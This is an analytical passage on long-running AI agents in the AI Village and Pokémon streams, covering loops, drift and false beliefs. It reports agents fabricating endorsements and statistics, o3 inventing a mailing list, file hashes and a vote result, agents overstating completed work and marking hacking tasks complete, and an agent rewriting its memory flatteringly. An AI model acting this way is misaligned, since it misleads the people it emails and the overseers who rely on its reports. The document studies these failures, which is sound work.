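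Many of the other agents pursued quantity. Sonnet 4.6 finished with 122,729 web pages on animal welfare, and GLM-5.2 with 81,364 "patterns" for the wellbeing of AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 wrote thousands of chapters of serial fiction, then a book of more than 4,600 poems. The organisers had asked the agents to maximise something, and page counts are easy to maximise but poor evidence of success. No reader could get through 122,729 pages, and the total doesn't show whether any animal is better off. In August Binksmith asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and several corrected themselves, but the mass production continued until November.

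Opus 4.6's goal was measured by a score, which it couldn't raise by writing more. It started with 500 units of Manifold's play money and borrowed another 5,000. On 5 August it promised to repay the loan, but two days later it refused because repayment would conflict with its goal. There was a market on whether it would repay, and it bet that it wouldn't. It ended with about 44 units in cash and about 45 bets still undecided. AI Digest's summary of the four months describes the borrowed money as donations, but the agent's own account and the title of a post listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* describe it as a loan.

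The agents still had difficulty contacting people. Email filters and failed logins blocked many attempts, and staff refused others. Most lasting relationships began either when someone wrote to an agent or after months of persistence. One correspondent, Muninn Alder, told Opus 4.5 that they had replied only because it disclosed, without being asked, that it was an AI.

The separate goals ended on 6 November 2026, and the organisers announced a short break before the next goal. AI Digest now lists about 60 models that have taken part in the Village, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The agents now produce far more than the staff can read, so the organisers have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who will study them and write up their findings.

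## Persistence, loops and abandoned goals

An agent that works unattended for weeks has to keep deciding whether to carry on with what it is doing. It can loop, repeating actions that have already failed, or abandon a goal that was within reach. It can also drift, working steadily on something else without deciding to give up the goal.

If a harness tells an agent to give up after a few failed attempts, the agent will escape some loops but will also abandon puzzles that are merely hard. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows why no fixed number of attempts suits every case. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a cave's exit lies to the east. If each search of the east would have a one-in-four chance of finding an exit that was there, then after ten failed searches the agent should be only 18% sure. If the chance were one in twenty, it should still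 be 71% sure and should probably keep looking. An agent rarely knows which case it is in. It also has to record its failed searches in its notes, or it will begin every search 80% sure.

### Mt. Moon and the search for Bill

Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon in its second run. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it walking in circles, trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inching along solid walls looking for exits. It took the obvious route when that was a trap and the correct one was longer. At the next run's average of about 250 actions an hour, 78 hours would be nearly 20,000 actions, more than half of the second run's 35,000.

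Claude never escaped its next loop. The story can't continue until the player talks to Bill, and Claude didn't realise this. It kept entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken, but wouldn't try anything new. A commenter, apparently describing the same run, reported that Claude's notes had filled with false statements about its progress and that it had become obsessed with the southern wall of Cerulean City. The stream's administrator said that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to start again.

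### Fainting on purpose

The best-known loop of the stream occurred in the third run, which used a new memory system. In the game, a player whose Pokémon have all fainted "blacks out" and returns to the last Pokémon Center they visited. Claude blacked out after about 25 hours in Mt. Moon, wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave, and deleted its notes on the route.

The game's map helped this mistaken belief persist. Route 4 runs on both sides of the Mt. Moon cave, and Claude knew from its training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. It therefore searched for a way to the city that avoided the cave, although there is none. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it decided it had gone the wrong way and let its team faint so that the game would move it outside.

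In *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row. Claude had written a strategy file for losing, called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", and favored it over all its other files. Each defeat sent Claude back to the Pokémon Center, which it took as progress because its notes wrongly placed the Center beyond the cave. Critic Claude strongly agreed that Claude had already beaten Mt. Moon.

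Fainting never got Claude through Mt. Moon. Claude reached Cerulean City after about 69 hours, once the critic had detected the loop and Claude had decided to go through the cave after all.

Some viewers called the deliberate defeats a sign of misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing aims its developers hadn't intended. Mills disagreed and compared the behaviour to hill climbing, a search method that only takes steps that seem to lead upwards. It can get stuck on a small hill because reaching a higher one means going down first. Claude was stuck in a similar way, with a plan that seemed to work and results too ambiguous to make it change course. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes blacked out on purpose instead of walking out, according to Google's report, *Gemini 2.5*, so the habit wasn't peculiar to Claude or its harness.

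*On getting unstuck*, an essay about how people and models get themselves stuck, uses the episode to show how a wrong assumption leads to bad ideas. It recommends occasionally exploring alternatives to one's strongest beliefs. Claude tended to do the opposite. One viewer noticed that it favoured places its notes mentioned often, which is a poor way to explore. On one occasion, it reached a ladder it had seldom seen, then ran back to check whether one it had seen hundreds of times led anywhere. It could also write that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, then search the wall again the next time it saw it.

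Mills concluded that additional software would keep fixing one loop and creating another, and that Claude needed a better underlying model. The evidence at the time was thin, with only one run each under the old and new memory systems. The new system made exploration somewhat more efficient, but it also gave Claude somewhere to store its blackout plan, and the time in Mt. Moon fell only from 78 hours to about 69. Later evidence supports Mills more strongly, since Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the cave in about 1,000 steps with a broadly similar harness.

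A reader of the essay thought it would be easier to ask Claude, with almost nothing else in its prompt, whether its plan sounded sensible. Critic Claude was supposed to give this kind of second opinion, but the notes it was checking already contained the mistake, which may be why it endorsed the plan at first.

### Weeks in Silph Co.

Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., compared with about 29,000 on everything before it. It needed the Card Key, but it treated items on the ground as worthless, more so than any earlier Claude model. For weeks it checked and rechecked the floors, passing right beside items without picking them up. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed the key as an unimportant character. It eventually picked up the key on one of its trips, for no apparent reason, after many viewers had given up hope.

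*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, a post from early 2026, argues that "persistence does wonders" and that a person who played as badly as Claude would have given up much earlier. Viewers regularly declared the run doomed and asked Hershey to intervene, but Claude went on to collect all eight badges and reach Victory Road.

That lesson depends on how forgiving Pokémon is. A player who loses a battle loses half their money and has to walk back, but can usually try again as often as they like. The stream had no deadline, and Hershey had free access to Claude's tokens, so an agent with even a tiny chance of success per attempt would probably succeed eventually.

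Persistence can also achieve very little. AI Digest recounts that OpenAI's o1 spent six days in the AI Village trying to send one email with a PDF attached, and failed in session after session. It corrected the recipient but lost the subject line, attached the wrong type of file, and opened the window for inserting photos instead of the one for attachments.

Repeated attempts are useful only if they differ enough for one to succeed. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* was struck by how little Claude experimented. It would stand still and deliberate, move one square up, deliberate again and move one square down, whereas a person, in the reader's view, would get bored and run as far as possible in every direction. Another viewer complained that Claude spent days looking for an entrance 30 squares to the right without walking more than 20 squares that way.

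The first reader wondered whether some equivalent of boredom would help an agent avoid loops. The post suggests that Claude may be so patient because it can't remember enough to get bored. This fits the calculation about the cave, since an agent that forgets its failures has no reason to lose confidence in its plan.

### Leaving too soon

Giving up is sometimes the right decision. Opus 4.5 left Erika's gym after about 8,000 wasted steps. When it came back, it almost immediately found the tree it had to cut. Opus 4.7 was much quicker to leave, with mixed results.

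This helped Opus 4.7 within a puzzle, because it would drop an approach that wasn't working and try another, but it wasted a lot of time between puzzles. When the model had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up caves. Flash would be useful to a human player, but Claude's harness already marked the walkable squares, so the darkness made no difference.

It also switched between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time, which added extra walking. In the step records, it enters a dungeon, does one or more other tasks elsewhere, and only later completes that dungeon. Viewers didn't entirely agree about this tendency. One thought Opus 4.7 was good at breaking out of loops but a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

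Leaving Victory Road set the earlier Claudes back especially far when one of their Pokémon knew Dig, an escape move that reset the boulders there. After using it, they often took a long time to repeat what they had already done because they remembered so little of it.

Opus 4.7 avoided this by luck. When it found the item that teaches Dig, its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make space. One viewer thought Dig would only have wasted time, since the model's notes were good enough for it to solve the boulder puzzles again. If so, better notes made giving up less damaging as well as less likely, because an agent that can pick up where it left off loses only travelling time.

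### Panic when the team is weak

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned worse when its team was in trouble. An appendix to *Gemini 2.5* calls this "agent panic". When the Pokémon were low on health or on power points, which limit how often they can use their moves, the model's reasoning kept repeating that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon at once. It sometimes stopped using its pathfinder altogether during these stretches, though the tool would have helped it get out. The panic happened often enough that viewers on Twitch learned to recognise it.

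The report describes a correlation that people noticed while watching, and it includes no count. The correlation could arise without the model feeling anything like fear. A team is most likely to be weak when the agent has been lost in a difficult cave for a long time, so the cave's difficulty may have contributed to both the panic and the bad decisions. The model's own text may also have contributed. After writing "heal the party" many times, a model has a prompt full of that phrase, which may make it more likely to repeat the phrase than to mention the pathfinder.

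Gemini could be patient when the threat was less immediate. After losing to Misty, the second gym leader, it spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout by about 25 levels in total, then won the rematch. It could also stick with a goal that had many steps. To use the move Flash, it caught ten different kinds of Pokémon, went back to a character who gives out the move, caught a Pikachu in a forest, made room for it in the team and taught it Flash.

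Karten and colleagues found a similar pattern in the battle half of their PokéAgent competition, where agents fought one another and didn't need to explore. After a small tactical mistake, weaker models made more mistakes and lost battles they could still have won. The researchers also showed the models' reasoning live beside the battles. In one match, Gemma-3-12B wrote a short assessment and chose a move that strengthened its attack, while its opponent, Qwen-3-14B, filled its panel with damage calculations. Qwen models sometimes got stuck rechecking basic facts, such as whether water beats fire.

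Gemini's panic led to hasty attempts to escape, while Qwen looped in its reasoning, rather than in its actions, until its time to choose a move ran out. Someone who saw only the result of the match would have blamed the loss on weak play.

Time pressure may have a similar effect outside games. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* who had worked with Terminal-Bench (a test of agents on command-line tasks) said some agents acted less rationally when given a deadline.

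### Drifting into spreadsheets

In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were notorious, according to Tekofsky, for neglecting their assigned goals and working on spreadsheets instead, for weeks. An agent that drifts like this is harder to spot than one stuck in a loop because it keeps finishing small pieces of work. Someone looking in briefly might assume that the spreadsheet was useful.

The Village gave agents more opportunity to drift than Pokémon did. They could use programs such as spreadsheets, which a Game Boy doesn't have, and they had nothing like badges to mark progress, so almost any organised activity could look relevant to a goal.

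An agent's saved memory probably made this worse. If the memory lists a spreadsheet as the current task, the agent reads this at the start of its next session and has a reason to continue. Tekofsky describes a similar case with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded its repeated trouble with an online shop as software errors and so expected its next misclick to be a software error too. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy of o3 would have drifted the same way, but GPT-5 also drifted, which makes pure accident less likely.

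Observers of Pokémon agents had the opposite complaint about GPT models. Karten and colleagues report that the models stuck to poor plans for hours or days. Both problems may come from the same tendency to keep working on the current task, which looks like stubbornness when the task is part of the model's goal and distraction when it isn't. Telling such a model to be more persistent could make it drift more.

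The same researchers found that Gemini models switched back and forth between contradictory goals, while Claude models followed false information for long periods once it had entered their context. These descriptions are useful summaries of what people saw, but they don't reliably characterize each company's models, because the models had different harnesses and histories.

### The executive-function argument

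*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* attributes most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble, including the deleted notes, to poor executive function. The post argues that Claude reasoned well over short stretches, such as battles, but still went wrong after it received a better memory system. Its clearest example is that Claude could train its Pokémon or move towards the next town, but couldn't do both at once. When its team was too weak to reach the end of a cave, Claude wouldn't decide to gain a few levels and then turn back. A regular viewer guessed that Claude would have got about ten times further with a person guiding it once an hour.

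One commenter replied that people get stuck in the same way. At eight or nine, the commenter got stuck in the first room of Pokémon Red, where the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Other children had the same problem. The commenter thought the post lumped together failures of memory, vision and executive function, and put more of the blame on memory. The post's author answered that people are far better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn from their mistakes.

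Many viewers blamed Claude's visual perception. Karten and colleagues quote one who thought no prompt could fix it because Claude "barely knows what up and down are."

The looping in Mt. Moon fits well with an explanation based on poor vision and memory. A player that can't tell a wall from an exit and forgets most of each lap around the cave will go in circles however well it plans. Opus 4.5, which had better vision and took better notes, got through quickly. But it was also better at noticing when events were repeating, so its success doesn't show which improvement mattered most.

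Claude's trouble at Silph Co. is harder to explain by poor memory, because Claude had decided that items didn't matter and ignored even the Card Key's text label. A better memory might have helped it notice that weeks of searching everywhere else had failed, but it would still have had to question its assumption about items.

Gemini offers a cleaner test because its text map made up for much of its poor vision and poor memory for places. It still got stuck where the goal looked close but required a detour. *Gemini 2.5* calls these places "topological traps." In the Rocket Hideout maze, an item and the correct staircase lie to the south, but the player has to go the long way round to reach them. In one Victory Road puzzle, the player must push a boulder from the upper right to the upper left and ignore the ladders and exits to the south.

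Yet the pathfinder, which ran on the same model, could solve the Rocket Hideout maze in one attempt. The model could therefore plan the detour, but it often failed to during normal play, when its context also contained its goals, summaries and a long record of other actions. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had suspected the same of Claude, whose long-term planning seemed fairly decent when it started from a clean context.

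"Executive function" is thus a fair name for what went wrong in Silph Co. and the topological traps, but it doesn't explain why. At least part of the problem was that when their context was crowded, the models didn't use abilities they had. Separate contexts for planning, navigation and fighting might help. But another commenter objected that an agent shows less about how well the model can organise itself if the developer has already divided up the work.

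The two explanations also led to different predictions. The post's author thought agents would need a new paradigm, while one commenter predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red within three months. In April 2025 Hershey told Engadget that "a small, tiny set of skills" might be all Claude still needed to beat the game. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a much more helpful harness. Claude finished Red a year later, after a series of modest improvements in vision, note-taking and noticing loops. No single breakthrough in planning preceded either success.

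### Later models on each failure

Claude models improved unevenly at handling loops. Four models released between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 reached the middle of the game faster than before but made no real progress beyond it. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, did worse than the slightly older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 got through Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon with little difficulty and needed only a few laps of Vermilion City to find the dock that earlier models had spent a long time looking for.

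It still got stuck in very long loops elsewhere, especially in the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.6 avoided most of these loops but spent months on the boulders in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 was the first Claude on the stream to get past every obstacle in the game.

Giving up also became less common. Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired in the Village and once spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which joined in late 2025, kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. But it sometimes found an easy way to declare a task finished, such as archiving every email at once when the goal was to get its inbox down to zero. In Pokémon, Opus 4.7's detours were more a waste of time than a failure to persist, because it generally returned to finish what it had left.

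Tekofsky found that GPT-5.2 hadn't repeated o3's habit of abandoning its goals to work on spreadsheets, although it had been in the Village only briefly by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 chess matches and making 18 museum exhibits, compared with Sonnet's 8 of each. But the late-2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. The agents that mass-produced web pages and chapters in 2026 stayed on the assigned topic, unlike o3.

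Newer models still lose a lot of time even early in Pokémon Blue. *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) counts the game frames an agent takes to win the first badge. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time, GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. The first badge comes before Mt. Moon, so these results don't show how the models would handle the places where earlier agents were stuck for weeks.

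Kimi K3 never reached the badge. It stalled around the point where the player delivers Professor Oak's parcel and receives a Pokédex, an electronic guide to the game's creatures. Kimi K3 had also had trouble with this errand in Hu's FireRed run.

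## False beliefs and made-up facts

Suppose an agent tells a charity that 500 people have used its website. If it misread a counter that showed 50, it made a plain error, which a second look at the counter should correct. If it copied the misreading into its notes and later decides that the counter must be broken because the two disagree, its notes have reinforced the error. If there was never a counter and the agent wrote 500 because the email seemed to need a number, the figure is a fabrication, even if nothing in the agent's reasoning suggests an intention to mislead. Occasionally the fabrication is announced, meaning that the agent's reasoning includes a plan to invent a figure, which the agent then carries out.

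The charity receives the same false sentence whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better vision prevents many plain errors, but an error reinforced by the agent's notes can persist unless someone also corrects the notes. If the agent acknowledges in its reasoning that it is making something up, a person can find the fabrication by reading that reasoning. Otherwise, they have to compare the claim with everything the agent had seen.

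*Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams of AI assistants, defines fabrication as flatly stating something that the information available to the assistant doesn't support. Hedged guesses don't count, and neither does accurately passing on someone else's claim, although the researchers label unsupported claims that assistants relay so they can trace how these spread. A whole group can therefore repeat a claim that only one member fabricated.

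Few of these cases count as self-deception in the ordinary sense, which is keeping a belief because it suits you despite having good evidence against it. A plain error doesn't meet that description, and an announced fabrication is an attempt to deceive somebody else. An agent whose harness has deleted the contrary evidence is misinformed. A reinforced error or an unannounced fabrication counts only if the contrary evidence was still in the agent's prompt, the false version served the agent's goal, and the agent actually believed it, which is the hardest condition to check.

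### How a guess turns into a fact

A reinforced error usually begins when an agent has to guess and writes the guess in its notes without marking it as one. After the harness replaces the original reasoning with a summary, the agent reads the note as something it found out earlier and acts on it. When the action fails, the agent explains the failure without questioning the note. It often writes down that explanation too, which adds a second false entry to its notes.

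The underlying mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose an agent writes down a guess that has a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 2. If it treats each later reading of its note as new evidence, twice as likely to appear if the guess is right as if it is wrong, five readings multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. This raises them to 48 to 1, or about 98%, although the agent has learned nothing. A prompt that repeats a claim in its goals, notes and summaries can have much the same effect on a language model, even though the model doesn't do this calculation.

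While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in that game, or trying to give it to a guard. In Blue, the thirsty guard lets the player through in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. He wants Tea only in the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen. Gemini confused the original with the remakes and at several points became convinced that it needed the Tea.

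This began as an error of recall. The harness helped it persist by keeping Gemini's goals and summaries in every prompt, and the copy of Gemini that reviewed its play could reinforce such mistakes as well as correct them. Searching couldn't easily disprove the belief, because an agent sees the same empty rooms whether an item doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet. Each failed search could therefore look like a reason to search somewhere else. Gemini could have disproved the belief by buying a lemonade and offering it to the guard.

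"Context poisoning" commonly means that false statements have spread through so much of an agent's context that correcting one leaves the others in place. At one point, Gemini planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping that a guard blocking an entrance would move.

Zhang's instruction to play the second run like a newcomer helped Gemini avoid several of these confusions, but it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge it needed in a few places.

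Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar visual mistake in the Rocket Hideout. After hours of looking for the lift, it mistook a stretch of grey wall for it, although it had seen the real lift earlier. The viewer who chronicled the run thought Claude was much more likely to make this kind of mistake when it really wanted the object to be there.

That would bring the episode close to self-deception, but the many references to a lift in Claude's prompt could also have made a vague grey shape look like one, whether or not Claude wanted to find it. Mentioning an exit mat had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the mat was really there. To separate the two explanations, one could fill Claude's notes with references to an object it had no reason to want and see whether it mistook walls for that object too.

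### Gemini 2.5 Pro's broken computer

In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its misclicks on faulty software. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account of the 2025 shop contest in Gemini's voice, lists the supposed faults. First, a drawing program opened whenever Gemini tried to proceed. A week later, Gemini couldn't get into the folder with its designs, and then its terminal, browser and email seemed to fail.

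On 9 July 2025 Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post anonymously. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces part of the text. Gemini called it a message in a bottle and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" rather than its own lack of strategy or effort. The Village's staff fixed Gemini's computer and talked with it until its messages became calmer.

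According to an editor's note in the T-shirt account, most of the bugs were Gemini's own mistakes, but its terminal did have a real fault at one point. This probably made the false belief harder to correct, because Gemini had no easy way to tell the real fault from its own mistakes.

Gemini's plea is better evidence of a reinforced error than of self-deception, although the belief that the software was broken gave it an excuse for selling nothing, and it could see other agents making sales. An agent that misjudges where it is clicking thinks it pressed the right button and sees the wrong thing happen, so broken software is a reasonable first guess. Each time Gemini misclicked after that, its notes supported the guess.

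Two regular observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026) how Gemini 2.5 Pro began to see a chat icon on its toolbar that wasn't there. When it clicked on the spot, the calculator opened, and this became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini also reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat program, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

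Corrections from staff worked for a while. When Binksmith told the agents in December 2025 that most of their problems were user error, Gemini wrote in its memory that the faults it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes." Yet during the chess tournament it asked the help desk to deal with "game-breaking bugs", and it quit when staff suggested it work around them. Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw the mistrust spread. At one point the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

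Telling agents to doubt themselves doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can also doubt things that are true. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes how Opus 4.5 checked whether it had replied to a reader's Substack comment about the gullibility of AI. The page showed a "1" beside the comment icon, but clicking the icon opened an empty reply form instead of the existing reply. Opus took the empty form as proof that it had never replied, and declared "a confirmed hallucination".

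### o3's list of 93 people

While the Village agents were planning their event for 100 people in 2025, o3's main task was to find a venue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 invented a budget, a phone and a contact list, which made the work harder for everyone. It assured the other agents that it could telephone venues, but it emailed only one venue in 26 days.

The mailing list supposedly had 93 people on it. o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent searching for the list could now find a real file with the right number in its name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents.

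o3 supplied more false evidence. According to AI Digest, it reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so anyone who reads one will naturally assume that the file exists.

Viewers in the chat repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but the agents kept looking. They may have had some reason to distrust viewers, who also sent them on pointless errands. Eventually Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets.

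Only o3 made up the list, but each agent wrote it into its own memory. An agent checking whether the list was real would then find it both in its own notes and in the other agents' messages. These looked like separate sources, but they all came from o3. The agents also believed that their sign-up form had received responses that were later lost. Binksmith told them that one of them had probably hallucinated this and that they had all recorded it.

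Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are told. She estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to it, about a sixth of the 48 hours they worked on the event.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a blog post from November 2025, suggests that some of o3's made-up facts began as placeholders, which it often used when it lacked information. When o3 was asked to set up a Twitter account while its memory was empty, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. When it was asked for a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe for the site. The placeholders were unusually plausible, and when o3 later condensed its memory, it tended to forget that they were fake. None of the other agents had this habit.

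A placeholder isn't deceptive while it is labelled as one, but it becomes a false statement when the label disappears. By then, o3 had no record that would let it notice. It was misinformed by what it had written earlier rather than deceiving itself, and it could have prevented much of this by putting the word "FAKE" in the invented name itself.

o3 also made things up that forgotten placeholders can't explain. During the event goal, viewers urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should remain leader. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking. Sonnet checked the count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. The organisers removed o3 from the Village after it had spread false information for months.

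### Endorsements that nobody gave

The Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing false claims. The emails show how such a claim can grow without anyone planning it. Two representatives of one charity, Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty, replied separately to the messages about the agents' benefits website, and both declined to use the site.

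Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool." It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". Its initial inference was wrong, and checking the original email could have corrected it.

The agents then added details. AI Village quotes emails claiming that Heifer found the tool valuable, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded (o3 had done that), and that a senior director had tested the tool personally. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until then perhaps the most truthful agent in the Village, claimed that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Claude Opus 4.1 described the two refusals in its emails as "Heifer International validated and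 deploying globally".

Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals and understood it correctly. Its memory, which the harness included in every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of an endorsement. The post calls this "doublethink". Of the Village's false claims, this is the best candidate for self-deception, because Opus had the contrary evidence in its prompt and the false version helped it promote its tool.

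But Opus may not have believed the claim. Promotional emails usually contain endorsements, and a language model writing one may invent them for that reason. This could be tested simply by asking Opus, outside the task of writing an email, whether Heifer had adopted the tool. If it said no, the emails would be fabrications meant for other people. If it said yes even with the refusal in its context, self-deception would be a fair description.

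The agents' emails about their puzzle game were mostly accurate at first, and no colleague had given them a misleading claim to start from. False claims took five to ten messages to appear. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used the game as a warm-up, and Haiku reported that major healthcare organisations had adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added invented testimonials and user numbers. In its reasoning beforehand, it mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" and didn't acknowledge that no such metrics existed.

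GPT-5 sent seven emails and made up similar endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and the post tentatively calls it the most honest agent in the Village so far. Seven emails is a small sample, because the Claudes often sent about that many emails about their puzzle before they began making false claims. Still, Gemini may have believed most of what it told people, including that its computer was broken.

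The agents overstated their work to the organisers as well. Claude Opus 4 inflated its count of completed benchmark tests, when it had mostly written descriptions of documents and built screens whose buttons did nothing. It made a perfunctory attempt to test one of these screens, gave up, then reported success and described features that didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no access to a robot. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong when it had never matched a pair of tiles.

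Agents outside the Village also make false reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, using ordinary requests that didn't encourage them to lie. All the agents sometimes guessed, simulated a result or switched to a different source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several created a file and presented it as one they had downloaded. The experiment makes it less likely that the Village's false reports came only from long memories, competition or other agents' influence.

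### Looking for intent in the reasoning

As of November 2025, the Village's organisers had not noticed any agent writing that it intended to lie and then lying. They then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. For example, agents gave made-up web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

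That is about one case per 1,700 summaries. It shows that agents sometimes make things up and say they are doing so, and that people watching casually for months can miss it. The ratio doesn't measure how readily agents lie, because most summaries cover clicking, typing and waiting, where an agent has no occasion to lie. A better denominator would be the number of times an agent had to report something it didn't know or hadn't done.

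Tekofsky doesn't describe how the review found cases or how many it missed. If it caught only a quarter of the announced fabrications in the summaries, the true number would be about 256. The review would also miss most of the claims about Heifer, because the organisers found no stated intention behind them in the Claudes' reasoning. A forgotten placeholder would also be hard to detect, because o3 might write openly that it was inventing a name and only present it as real days later.

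The summaries may also be inaccurate. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes the reasoning that viewers see for the Gemini agents. Some of this reasoning began with phrases such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which looks like a summariser restating its role. Gemini 2.5 Pro once congratulated its rivals in the chat while its displayed reasoning called them "smug bastards". Gemini may have hidden its opinion of them, or the summariser may have invented the insult. A search of the summaries could therefore find intentions that the agent never had, or miss some that it did.

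Experiments can record intentions more directly. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents play repeated games in which each agent planned in private, announced what it would do, and then acted. The researchers could check whether an agent that broke its word had already planned to. Experiments of this kind have reported that agents that broke their word had overwhelmingly planned to do so, which seems hard to reconcile with 64 cases in 109,000.

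The experiment's design may explain part of the difference, because an agent with a separate private planning stage has an obvious place to write down that it will cheat. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world where they gathered resources and talked freely, with no mention of deception or strategy in their prompts. Deception still occurred, and was most common among agents with fully aligned goals (28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% among competitors and 19.31% in mixed groups). The Village agents also mostly worked towards shared goals, so a low count of stated intentions to deceive is weak evidence that they rarely misled one another.

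### Taking themselves for humans, then for test subjects

Some of the agents' false beliefs were about themselves. In early 2025 they occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. o3's nonexistent telephone may be another example, since a human organiser would have had one. Sonnet 4.5 told a podcast host in one of its puzzle emails that it had followed the host's channel "for years".

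A likely cause is that models learn mostly from text written by people. Someone who writes about organising a party generally expects to attend, so a model continuing the plan is likely to write as if it will attend too, unless its prompt includes a reminder that it has no body.

By late 2025 the agents more often assumed that they were being trained or evaluated. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", though the date and day number were right. Kozobarich and Horwitz connect this belief to a general tendency of Gemini 3 models not to accept that time has passed since their training data ended. A model that takes an earlier year to be the current one can explain the later date on its calendar by assuming that it is in a simulation.

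An agent's guess that it is in a simulation has some basis, because developers do test models in artificial environments, and the Village was an experiment with an audience. But the Village's emails reached real people, so an agent that acted as though nothing outside its computer was real could do harm. Nobody has shown that this belief led to any of the false claims. The fabricated endorsements came mainly from Claude models, while the clearest talk of a simulation came from Gemini 3 Pro.

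During the chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro also seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer and that this person was slowing down for lack of coffee.

Gemini 3 Pro also rewrote an event in its own favour. In December, Binksmith told the agents that the Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, and Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the faults. The volunteer couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and left out Binksmith's message. This could reasonably be called self-deception, because Gemini 3 Pro had the real sequence of events available when it wrote the flattering version, and later sessions would have only that version to read.

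### False beliefs in 2026

In early 2026, Tekofsky judged that the newer agents were more truthful than those of a year before. GPT-5.2, for instance, hadn't invented a phone or a budget. That spring's fundraising posts were also more careful than the emails about Heifer. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) gave only a small "confirmed" total and linked to a public tracker where readers could check it.

Agents still exaggerated what they had finished. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog mentioned that Village agents had cheated at a hacking exercise by marking tasks as complete. AI Digest's November 2026 profile, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the agent as cooperative and eager to help but says it "overstates completions".

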